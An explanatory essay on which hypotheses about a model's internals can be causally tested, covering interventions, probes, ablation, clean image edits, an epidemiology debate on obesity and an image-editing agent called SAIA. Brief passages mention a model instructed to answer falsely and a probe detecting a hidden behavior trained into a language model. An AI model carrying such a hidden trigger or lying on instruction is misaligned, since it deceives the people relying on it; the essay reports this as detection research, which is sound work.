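# Which Hypotheses About a Model Can Be Causally Tested, and Which Cannot

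## What it means to test a claim about a model causally

In a causal test of a machine-learning model, a researcher deliberately changes one thing about the model or its input, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the output changes. Such tests are part of interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. Developers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but they do not write what it learns, so they have to find out after training what the network uses. Researchers often claim that a model relies on some concept, here meaning a property that a person can name and that the model may or may not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines concepts more broadly, as reusable units of information that may have no human name, but a hypothesis stated in words can only be about concepts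 that have one.

An imaginary image classifier sorts photographs into "workplace" and "home". Someone who has looked through its outputs might hypothesize that it relies on the color of the chair, since it usually labels photographs with gray chairs "workplace". They could also hypothesize that it relies on the telephone being to the left of the computer, or on the scene looking professional.

The three hypotheses may all be true of the classifier, but they are not equally easy to test, because a test needs an edit that changes the concept and nothing else that affects the output. The color of the chair is a local concept, because it belongs to one object, which a researcher can recolor while leaving the other pixels alone. "Left of" is a relational concept, because it holds between two objects. Reversing it requires moving the telephone or the computer, which also changes what is visible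 behind them and how far each one is from the edge of the picture. Looking professional is a diffuse concept. The lighting, the furniture, the state of the desk and people's clothes may all contribute to it, so there is no single region to edit.

### Where a researcher can intervene

The classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each color at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. The activations differ from one photograph to the next, while the weights stay the same. Language models work the same way, except that the input is text and every layer computes activations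 for each word or word fragment.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) splits an image classifier into two parts at some layer: an encoder that turns pixels into activations, and a head that turns those activations into a class. Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. On that view, "gray chair" is a particular pattern of numbers, and a photograph's activations contain more or less of it. The head may not use that pattern to choose a class, even when the activations contain it.

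A researcher can intervene on a model's input, its activations, or its training. Changing the input could mean recoloring the chair and running the classifier again. To change the activations, the researcher keeps the photograph the same and sets some activations to zero or to an average (ablation), adds a fixed vector to them (steering), or copies in the values that the network computed for another photograph (an interchange intervention). Changing the training could mean retraining the classifier on photographs in which chair color no longer correlates with the label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four targets, because they separate raw activations from learned re-descriptions of them and list the model's weights as a separate target. Training is the usual way to change weights, though some methods edit them directly.

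These interventions test different claims. Recoloring the chair tests whether the finished classifier's output depends on the color, regardless of the mechanism. Changing activations tests whether the output depends on a particular internal part, and connecting that part to color requires a further argument. Retraining tests what the classifier would have learned from other data, but strictly speaking it produces a different classifier.

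### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) also calls the lower two "seeing" and "doing". The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the levels with examples from medicine. What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether a headache will go away if the patient takes an aspirin is a question about an intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped the headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns what would have happened to the same person on the same occasion without the pill. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it.

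Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let y be the output (refuse or comply) and h the activations at some layer.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records which ones the model refused, and checks whether h predicts refusal. It does if p(y | h), the probability of refusal among runs with a given h, differs from p(y), the overall probability of refusal. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might respond to violent vocabulary, and that response could influence both h and the refusal even if h has no effect on the refusal.

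An intervention replaces p(y | h) with

p(y | do(h := h′))

This is the probability of output y when the researcher sets h to h′, regardless of the value the prompt would have produced, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Without the "do", the expression would cover only runs in which h happened to equal h′. Because the researcher sets h, the prompt's vocabulary no longer determines it, and an earlier layer can no longer explain the link between h and refusal. If refusals become more or less frequent, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that changing h at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that h is the refusal mechanism, and it does not guarantee the same effect on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that the researcher did not try.

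A counterfactual question concerns one run. For example, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. The answer supports a claim about that run. To extend the claim to other prompts, the researcher needs a structural model, an explicit account of which variables inside the network affect which others. Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the observed run, set the variable to its new value, and compute the outcome with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activations it computes for the Colosseum. They argue that copying in those activations carries out only the second step, and so most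 counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional.

That may be too strict for a neural network. With random sampling switched off, the network has no hidden background conditions to infer, so the same prompt and weights always give the same activations. Rerunning it with one layer changed computes exactly what the output would have been with that change. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept rather than specific activation values, such as whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognized it as harmful. Rerunning the model can't determine which activations that recognition would have changed, so someone has to decide. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when copying activations amounts to counterfactual reasoning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

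### From decoding a concept to changing it

Much of the older evidence about the insides of models was associational. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 built a large catalogue of the information they could find in activations. Their main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. To build one for the workplace classifier, a researcher would record activations for many photographs, label each photograph by the color of the chair, and fit the weights.

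A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's own computation. It may detect something that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. It may detect information that later layers never use. A sufficiently complex probe can also fit noise. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this last problem. A researcher fits the same probe to random labels and subtracts its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. A large difference is evidence that the activations contain the property, but not that the model uses it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) similarly notes that detecting a concept in an image model's activations does not reveal which classes the concept affects, if any. To find that out, a researcher has to perturb the activations along the concept's direction and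 measure how the prediction changes.

One remedy is to delete what the probe found and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. If w is the direction of the probe's weights, the procedure replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This removes the part of h that lies along w and keeps the rest. The erasure method then fits a new probe to what is left and repeats the removal. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on that property. A null result needs careful interpretation, however, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and the deletion may be incomplete or damage other concepts.

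Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe relies on with the features that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break an existing truth probe's direction into smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a fixed list, here of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would have given fewer than one. Then they ablated features and counted how often the answer flipped. Ablating features near the top of both lists flipped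 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues picked the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, so we should expect removing them to change the output more. The 6 percent figure is more informative, because ablating the probe-only features changed few answers even though it moved the probe's own score about five times as much as ablating the shared ones. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with 12.2 percent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones. In this one model and task, the probe's weights were therefore a weak but not useless guide to what the model used. On 800 statements, removing the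 shared features turned 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, without making the model more accurate, so these features did not simply control honesty.

Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend them for finding candidate concepts, which a researcher then tests by intervention, and for tasks that only require detection. Detection can work whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe to detect inputs that triggered a hidden behavior researchers had trained into a language model, and the probe separated them from ordinary inputs almost perfectly.

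### Necessary, sufficient and still not unique

Suppose an intervention on some component does change the behavior. It is tempting to call that component the mechanism. Researchers usually ask for two more things first. A component, or a circuit (a connected subset of the network), is necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior weaken or disappear. It is sufficient if it produces the behavior by itself, while everything outside it runs on activations from some reference input. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Let M be a measure of the behavior, averaged over test prompts:

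necessity = 1 − M(component ablated) / M(original model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(original model)

If a model normally refuses 80 percent of harmful requests, it might refuse 20 percent after a researcher ablates the component and 60 percent with only the component left intact. The component then scores 0.75 on both measures, because ablating it removes three quarters of the original refusal rate and leaving only it intact preserves three quarters.

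A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. If two components each respond to weapons in a prompt, and either one is enough to set off a refusal, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in language models, where other components can partly make up for an ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect. A component can also be necessary for a behavior only because it is necessary for almost everything. Ablating a model's whole first layer would stop it from refusing, but would also stop it from writing sentences. Barez and colleagues therefore add a score for specificity, which compares the effect on the target behavior with the effects on other behaviors. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at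 once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard for necessity. They treat "this output needed that component" as a counterfactual claim about a particular run, which no average over prompts can establish.

More than one circuit may pass all of these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each of these had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. The team also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons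 that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the count. A search of the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits. These are all toy models, and nobody can list the circuits of a large language model, so the figures themselves do not carry over. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid interpretations to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

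How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or control the XOR network can use any of the 85 circuits, as long as it keeps working on new inputs. For someone who wants to know how the network actually computes XOR, the tests above can't determine which of the 85 is right. The claim that a classifier relies on the color of a chair is weaker. It is compatible with many different circuits for color, so an intervention that changes only the color can support it without identifying the mechanism.

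## What makes an edit clean, and when no clean edit exists

Recoloring the chair supports a claim about color only if the color is all that changed. Suppose a researcher uses a photo editor to turn the gray chair red, and the classifier's "workplace" score drops. The red might be brighter than the gray, the edit might also have recolored a strip of carpet, or the new color might have left a hard edge that no camera would produce. Any of these could lower the score even if the classifier doesn't use the color of chairs.

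A clean edit rules such explanations out. It has to meet four conditions:

- It changes the concept. People who look at the edited photograph should agree that the chair is red.
- It changes nothing else that affects the output.
- It gives the same result however the researcher makes it. Recoloring the chair by hand should move the score as much as having an image generator do it.
- It yields an input that the model could plausibly meet in use.

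The requirement to change nothing else has a precise counterpart in philosophy, James Woodward's 2003 definition of an ideal intervention, which Dong sets out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y sets X regardless of X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by another route. Here X is the color of the chair and Y is the score. A researcher who recolored chairs only in badly lit photographs and compared them with unedited photographs taken in good light would violate the independence requirement, even if every edit were perfect. Comparing each photograph with its own edited copy avoids this problem.

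Epidemiologists use the term "consistency" for the condition that the method of intervention should not matter. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025) define it as requiring that a treatment has no hidden versions and that the outcome that arises naturally equals the one that arises from intervention. So a classifier should give a photograph of a chair recolored red the same score it would have given if the chair had been red all along. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains that versions of a treatment may still differ, as long as the differences do not meaningfully alter the effect. A test of "red" can use any shade if the classifier reacts to all shades alike, which the researcher can check by trying several.

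Plausibility matters because a strange input can change the output just by being strange. The classifier learned from photographs, so its output for an image with a chair-shaped patch of flat color is weak evidence about how real chairs affect its output.

### Separating the concept from the side effect

Few edits meet all four conditions, so it helps to write down what an unclean one measures:

observed change = concept effect + side effect + interaction

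Each term is a change in the model's score. Let f(c, s) be the score when the concept has value c and the unintended feature has value s, with 0 for the original value and 1 for the new one. An unclean edit changes both, so it compares f(1, 1) with f(0, 0). The terms are

concept effect = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

side effect = f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

and they add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) exactly. The interaction is whatever the two changes do together beyond the sum of what each does alone.

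In an invented example, a researcher suspects that the workplace classifier relies on formality, and uses an image generator to turn a formal office scene into a casual one. The generator replaces the suits with sweaters, but it also makes the light warmer and dimmer. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a drop of 0.30. The researcher then makes a control edit, which gives the original photograph the same warm, dim light but leaves everyone in a suit. The score falls to 0.72, a drop of 0.18. If the changes in formality and lighting don't interact, an assumption called additivity, formality accounts for the remaining 0.12.

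The control edit can't show whether the interaction is zero, because nobody has measured f(1, 0), the score for casual clothes in the original light. Even without additivity, 0.12 is how much casual clothes lower the score in warm, dim light, from f(0, 1) = 0.72 to f(1, 1) = 0.60. Applying that figure to the original light requires additivity, which could be wrong. The classifier might use clothes only when dim light makes the scene ambiguous and ignore them in a brightly lit office, in which case f(1, 0) would be 0.90.

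The result also depends on the scale. A two-class classifier usually computes log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts them to a probability p at the end. If the two changes add in log-odds rather than in probability, casual clothes in the original light would lower the score only from 0.90 to 0.84. The calculation also assumes that lighting was the only side effect. If the generator also removed a computer monitor, the 0.12 includes the effect of removing it.

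### The dispute over obesity

Epidemiologists have argued since 2008 about causes that nobody can change cleanly. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) criticized studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. The studies compared people by body mass index (BMI) without specifying how a person's BMI was supposed to change. They argued that different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI might lead to different mortality. Exercise, for instance, might protect the heart in ways that have nothing to do with weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a 2016 critique, quotes their conclusion that the outcome of being assigned a BMI of 20 is "too vague a concept".

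*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) takes the same view of "weight loss", which can come from diet or exercise but also from depression, cancer or amputation. It recommends naming a procedure, such as weight loss through at least 30 minutes of vigorous exercise a day. Hernán applied the argument to drinking water in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). The answer depends on the water, and drinking from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak might well have been fatal. He advises specifying the intervention until no meaningful vagueness remains.

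Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that an effect can be well defined even if nobody can produce the cause in isolation. In his account, do(obesity = x) stands for a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and lets the body respond as it normally would. Diet and exercise have side effects, but Pearl attributes these to diet and exercise, not to obesity. Nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how tire pressure affects the ride. Similarly, a researcher who can vary only cigarette advertising may still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer. Pearl argues that this effect is a stable biological fact, so it also holds in places where people respond to advertising differently.

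The 2016 critique warned that Hernán's approach would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a 2017 commentary, replied that the approach requires interventions to be sufficiently specific, but people need not be able to carry them out. If so, both sides accept hypothetical interventions but disagree about whether "set obesity to x" is specific enough when it names no method.

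Dong thinks this depends on why the studies conflict, and compares obesity with total cholesterol. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In Dong's imaginary trial, patients with a medium total develop heart disease 20 percent less often than patients with a high one. The result has no causal interpretation, because a medium total might mean medium levels of both or a lot of LDL with little HDL. Even an ideal intervention on the total would be ambiguous, since someone would have to choose the mixture of LDL and HDL. The remedy is to study the two separately.

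The conflicting results on obesity might come entirely from the side effects of diet and exercise. Dong points out that Hernán and Taubman never showed that obesity itself has inconsistent effects. Whether it does depends on how fat tissue causes disease. If its effects are consistent, researchers could estimate how exercise affects mortality other than through obesity and subtract that, just as the control edit subtracts the effect of the lighting.

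More recent work treats consistency as a matter of degree. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) says there is a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology satisfies it strictly, and asks researchers to state which variations their estimates combine. Knaeble and colleagues propose calculating how sensitive a conclusion is to violations of consistency. The debate continued in 2025, when Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues evaluated the assumption in applied research in *Inconsistent consistency*. Two of them, Prins and Schwartz, co-wrote a 2016 paper that Dong lists among those in favor of admitting more kinds of causes.

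Pearl's reply seems stronger for obesity than for many concepts in machine learning. Fat tissue exists whether or not anyone measures it, and organs respond to it, so a minimal intervention would have something definite to change. The workplace classifier receives only pixels, and it may not have learned anything that corresponds to "professional". If it hasn't, the effect of making a scene more professional could depend entirely on which pixels the editor changes, just as the effect of changing total cholesterol depends on which type of cholesterol changes.

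### Edits that change several variables at once

The problem is even harder in psychology. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both "fat-handed", meaning that they affect the outcome by routes other than the intended variable, and "soft", meaning that they shift the variable without overriding its other causes. For example, therapy meant to reduce worry may also improve sleep, and the patient's worry will still depend on work and family. According to Eronen, there are no conceptual tools for inferring causes from such interventions.

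Dong is more optimistic about interventions with only one fault. Economists routinely learn from soft interventions, which they call instruments, and researchers can sometimes subtract a known side effect. But Dong largely agrees with Eronen about interventions with two or more faults, which Dong suspects will rarely be usable.

Interventions on models often have both faults. Steering is soft because it adds a vector to activations that still depend on the prompt, and Joshi and colleagues warn that the vector may entangle several concepts. But model researchers have one large advantage over psychologists. Eronen also worries that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only at the level of groups, and that group results don't show what causes what in an individual. Model researchers can run a network with the same weights on the same photograph before and after an edit, so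 they always compare an individual with itself. They can also easily run thousands of control edits. This makes subtraction far more practical for models than for patients, though it only corrects for side effects that researchers have thought to look for.

### Defining the variable comes first

Causal inference assumes that the variables have already been defined. Researchers must decide what counts as formal before they can test whether formality affects a score, and each definition produces a different causal question. Similarly, "helpful" could mean answering the user's request, or answering it without exposing the developer to legal liability. Deleting a disclaimer from a medical answer might make it more helpful in the first sense but less helpful in the second.

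A researcher can replace the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between words in a language model, and know exactly which numbers changed. Even with an edit this precise, the claim that the head "makes the model truthful" still depends on someone's judgment about which answers are truthful.

Researchers can at least make these judgments reproducible. They can write the definition in plain language, have a language model apply it to each text, and have people check a sample of the labels and edits. If they publish the labeling procedure with the code, others can dispute or refine the definition. Checking the edits also reveals unintended changes that an automatic rewriter tends to make. Some of these cancel out if the researcher rewrites each text twice.

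Narrowing a concept's definition makes it easier to test, but the test can end up being about a different concept. Dong discusses race. Scholars disagree about whether race is biological, social or both, and therefore about what an intervention on it would change. Alexandre Marcellesi imagined a society with two racial groups that are identical in everything else that affects wages, so that only race could explain a wage gap. Dong doubts that "race" in such a society is still the concept people wanted to study. Similarly, a researcher who defines "professional" as "wearing a suit" can make the edit easily, but only tests whether the classifier relies on suits.

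### Whether adding rain should also wet the road

Another imaginary classifier sorts photographs of roads into "safe" and "dangerous", and a researcher wants to know whether it relies on rain. Adding falling rain but leaving the road dry makes the photograph look odd, because rain wets roads. If the edit also wets the road, the score may change because of the wet road rather than the rain.

The right edit depends on the question. The total effect of rain on the score includes the effects of its consequences, so an edit that measures it should also make the road wet. The direct effect holds such intermediate variables fixed, so testing whether the classifier responds to the falling rain itself requires a road that looks the same in both photographs. Roads stay wet after a shower, so the researcher can compare a wet road in the rain with a wet road just after the rain stops. Both photographs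 are plausible, and the comparison isolates the falling rain, at least for wet roads.

The causes of rain raise a similar problem. Pearl describes a disagreement with the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele about the effect of a town's temperature. VanderWeele pointed out that a change in temperature might require changes in wind speed and air pressure. Pearl would hold those two at their current values, change only the temperature and observe what follows. Applying this rule literally to a sunny photograph would mean making the road wet but leaving the sky blue, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the input be plausible.

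Some image editors now add the consequences of an edit automatically. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, Komanduri and Wu (2026) use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to list the concepts in a picture and propose which ones cause which. When the user changes a concept, their method updates the concepts downstream of it and tries to preserve the rest. In one example, changing rainy weather to dry weather also dries a person's hair. For a researcher testing only whether a model relies on rain, the dry hair would be a side effect. Komanduri and Wu tested the method on 150 images and had a vision-language model check whether the intended changes were visible. The method scored 0.81 on average, against 0.77 and 0.71 for two standard editing methods, and it altered the pictures least. These scores measure how well the editor carried out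 the proposed consequences, not whether the proposals were correct.

So whether a change counts as a consequence or a side effect depends partly on what the researcher already believes about the causes. This can make a hypothesis impossible to refute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. In Sofia's model, A causes B, so setting B to 5 should leave A unchanged. Omar finds an action that always makes B equal to 5, but it also always makes A equal to 1. Sofia keeps her model and replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If she can say this whenever A changes, nothing Omar does can refute her model. Similarly, a researcher who dismisses every edit with an unwelcome result as unclean makes their own hypothesis impossible to refute. One safeguard is to have people judge the edited photographs before anyone sees the classifier's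 scores.

### Three reasons why a hypothesis may resist testing

Sometimes the edit is undefined. "The classifier relies on the scene looking professional" is not yet testable, because people could follow the instruction "make it less professional" in incompatible ways. A better image editor would need the same instruction, so it would not help. Defining "professional" would help, as would splitting it into parts, the way researchers split total cholesterol into LDL and HDL. A researcher can also run the test under several reasonable definitions. If they all lead to the same conclusion, the choice of definition matters less.

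In other cases the concept is clearly defined but never varies alone. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment that always shifts with topic. They discuss a type of sparse autoencoder that learns concepts from the differences between paired texts. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, the method recovers some mixture of the two, and more pairs of the same kind will not separate them. Better tools can often solve this problem. If all the sad texts in a collection are about funerals and all the happy ones are about weddings, a person or a language model can write a cheerful text about a funeral. But no tool can reverse "the telephone is to the left of the computer" without moving at least one of the objects. Researchers then have to vary the accompanying changes, for example by moving the telephone in some edits, the computer in others, and both in others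 without reversing their order.

A hypothesis may also have rivals that predict the same result under every available edit. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of hypotheses an equivalence class and say a hypothesis is identifiable only up to its class. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Suppose the workplace classifier relies either on gray chairs or on chairs of any neutral color. Turning gray chairs red would lower the score under either hypothesis, so editing more photographs this way would not tell them apart. Turning the chairs white would, because the score would fall only if the classifier relies on gray chairs specifically.

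Some rival hypotheses predict the same output for every possible photograph and differ only in what happens inside the network, like the 85 circuits that all computed XOR. Editing inputs cannot distinguish them, so a researcher has to intervene on activations, and even that may leave several candidates. The intervention also requires an alignment map, which assigns each variable in the hypothesis to a part of the activations. Without limits on this map, researchers can match any network to any algorithm, so a match is informative only if they restrict the map in advance.

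## Testing by editing images

A researcher who edits images needs only the classifier's scores before and after the edit, not an alignment map or access to the network's activations. The steps are simple enough for a language model to carry out the whole experiment, including choosing what to test.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that tests hypotheses about a vision model by editing images. An agent is a language model that can run software tools, examine the results and choose its next step. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. It receives a vision model and the name of an object the model should recognize, and tries to find out which other attributes of a picture raise or lower the model's score for that object.

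### One run of SAIA

In one run, the object was a teddy bear. SAIA begins with real photographs. One of its tools returns the 15 highest-scoring images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and another describes what a set of images has in common. SAIA uses the results to list hypotheses. Its instructions suggest considering factors such as the setting, the age or gender of the people, the lighting and the camera angle.

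SAIA then writes short programs to test the hypotheses. A program can generate new images from a description, or edit an existing image according to an instruction such as "make it winter", and pass the results to the model for scoring. The editing tool comes closer to a clean edit because it starts from the same picture. But according to the tool's documentation, SAIA should ask for replacements rather than removals. If SAIA replaces the flowers in a vase with branches, a lower score could be due to the missing flowers or the new branches.

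After several experiments, SAIA concluded that the model favored teddy bears in educational settings. Its predecessor, MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024), also proposed hypotheses and tested them with generated and edited images, but it would have stopped there because it had no separate stage for checking its conclusion.

SAIA tests its conclusion on new images. A second copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. In the teddy bear run, the first ten would show teddy bears in educational settings and the other ten would show them elsewhere. An image generator draws all twenty, and the model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA goes back to experimenting. In this run, pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, rather than educational settings in general, so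 SAIA revised its hypothesis and began another round. It can run up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but most runs end after two to four.

This final check compares two groups of different pictures, so it is not an edit in the sense used so far. The descriptions hold the attribute constant within each group and let everything else vary, so other details roughly average out, except those the generator tends to add along with the attribute. For example, a generator asked for a classroom will often draw children, so a model that relies on children would score the classroom pictures higher even if classrooms had no effect on its score. SAIA could tell the two apart only because the pictures differed in whether a child was interacting with the bear.

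When Li and colleagues asked their image generator for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man. When the generator drew mostly men, SAIA needed more rounds to discover that a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man, but it found this at every ratio of men to women they tried. They also made the generator ignore SAIA's description in half of all requests, and SAIA detected the problem in 80 percent of the affected trials.

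The team then ran SAIA on two widely used models and reported that CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, relies on classrooms to recognize teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In generated images, YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. The gap was wider in real photographs, where the scores were 0.49 and 0.07. The wider gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence, because the researchers selected these photographs instead of editing them, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera, for example, which would make them easier to detect. CLIP's gap for teachers was smaller in real photographs (0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without) than in generated images (0.22 and 0.17).

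### A benchmark of planted reliances

Nobody knows for certain what CLIP relies on, so testing SAIA on CLIP can't show how often SAIA is right. Li and colleagues therefore built 130 models with known reliances, each by combining two existing models. In a bus detector that relies on the color red, for example, an object detector scores the image for buses, and a second model checks whether the bus is red. The combined model returns the original score if the bus is red and a reduced score if it isn't. The researchers can make the reliance stronger or weaker by changing the size of the reduction.

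The reliances fall into 18 categories, which cover five colors, two materials, six settings such as a kitchen or a beach, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella or a bicycle that someone is riding), and the age or gender of a person with the object. Some of the models reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron.

SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of checking. They also predicted them better than MAIA's did, even when MAIA had the same tools and language model. SAIA's descriptions beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs too, so the improvement didn't come only from making more attempts. The margin was moderate. When another language model compared the descriptions with what the models actually relied on, it chose SAIA's about 60 percent of the time. SAIA did worse on the reversed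 stereotypes, probably because both its language model and its image generator are biased toward the usual associations.

The design also limits the benchmark to reliances on features that the second model could already detect. That model was either SigLIP, which judges whether an image matches a text prompt, or FairFace, which labels faces by attributes such as age and gender. The example of a bicycle being ridden involves a relation, but no model in the benchmark relies on one object being to the left of another, or on a mood. SAIA's results therefore don't measure how well it would find such reliances.

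A researcher could add some by giving SigLIP the prompt "a professional-looking office" and building a detector that relies on the resulting score. That score might not match people's judgments of what looks professional, but the researcher would know in advance what the detector relies on. This would test directly whether an agent with an image editor can discover a diffuse reliance.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues planted two attributes at once. They chose five pairs, such as a bench being wooden and being on a beach, and built two models for each. The AND model gives a high score only if both attributes are present, and the OR model does so if at least one is.

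| | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA, AND models | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MAIA, AND models | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SAIA, OR models | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| MAIA, OR models | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80 percent of the AND models and 20 percent of the OR models. When a model relies on either of two attributes, single edits make this hard to find because the remaining attribute keeps the score high. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stopped too early, after finding one attribute, but that can't be the whole explanation because it found neither attribute in three of the five OR models. For the bench, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which overlaps with both attributes but names neither.

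With only five models of each kind, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if SAIA were equally good at both kinds.

### Testing a description of a single neuron

Researchers can use the same approach on one part of a network. They often describe a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most and naming what those images share. As with a probe, the name may refer to something that merely accompanies what actually activates the neuron.

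Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test proposed descriptions of neurons by generating images that match them. They take the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crop each to the region where the neuron responds, and group the crops that look alike. For each group, they use CLIP to pick the best-matching concepts from a fixed list. An image generator then draws each concept several times, and they measure how often the neuron responds strongly. For one neuron in a small image classifier, CLIP picked both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron responded strongly to 26 percent of the beard drawings and 98 percent of the coat drawings.

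Ji and colleagues assigned concepts to neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and these concepts activated their neurons 86 percent of the time on average. Concepts from an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, did so 58 percent of the time when it used the same list of about 3,000 common words. The comparison favors Ji and colleagues' method because it discards names that fail the test. The researchers also excluded neurons that didn't respond much more strongly to any image than to a typical one, so the 86 percent applies only to neurons with a distinct preference.

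A picture of a curly coat normally includes the rest of the dog, so the test shows that pictures generated from the phrase activate the neuron, but not whether the coat itself does. Editing a picture to straighten the dog's hair would be a more specific test. Neither test would show that the classifier uses the neuron to choose a label.

### Where concepts drop out

Experiments with edited images involve many decisions about which cases to keep. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) describe theirs in unusual detail. They studied where in two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, information about objects, attributes and relations affects the answer. They edited an image so that the model's answer changed, then copied activations from the run on the original image into the run on the edited one and looked for the places where this restored the original answer.

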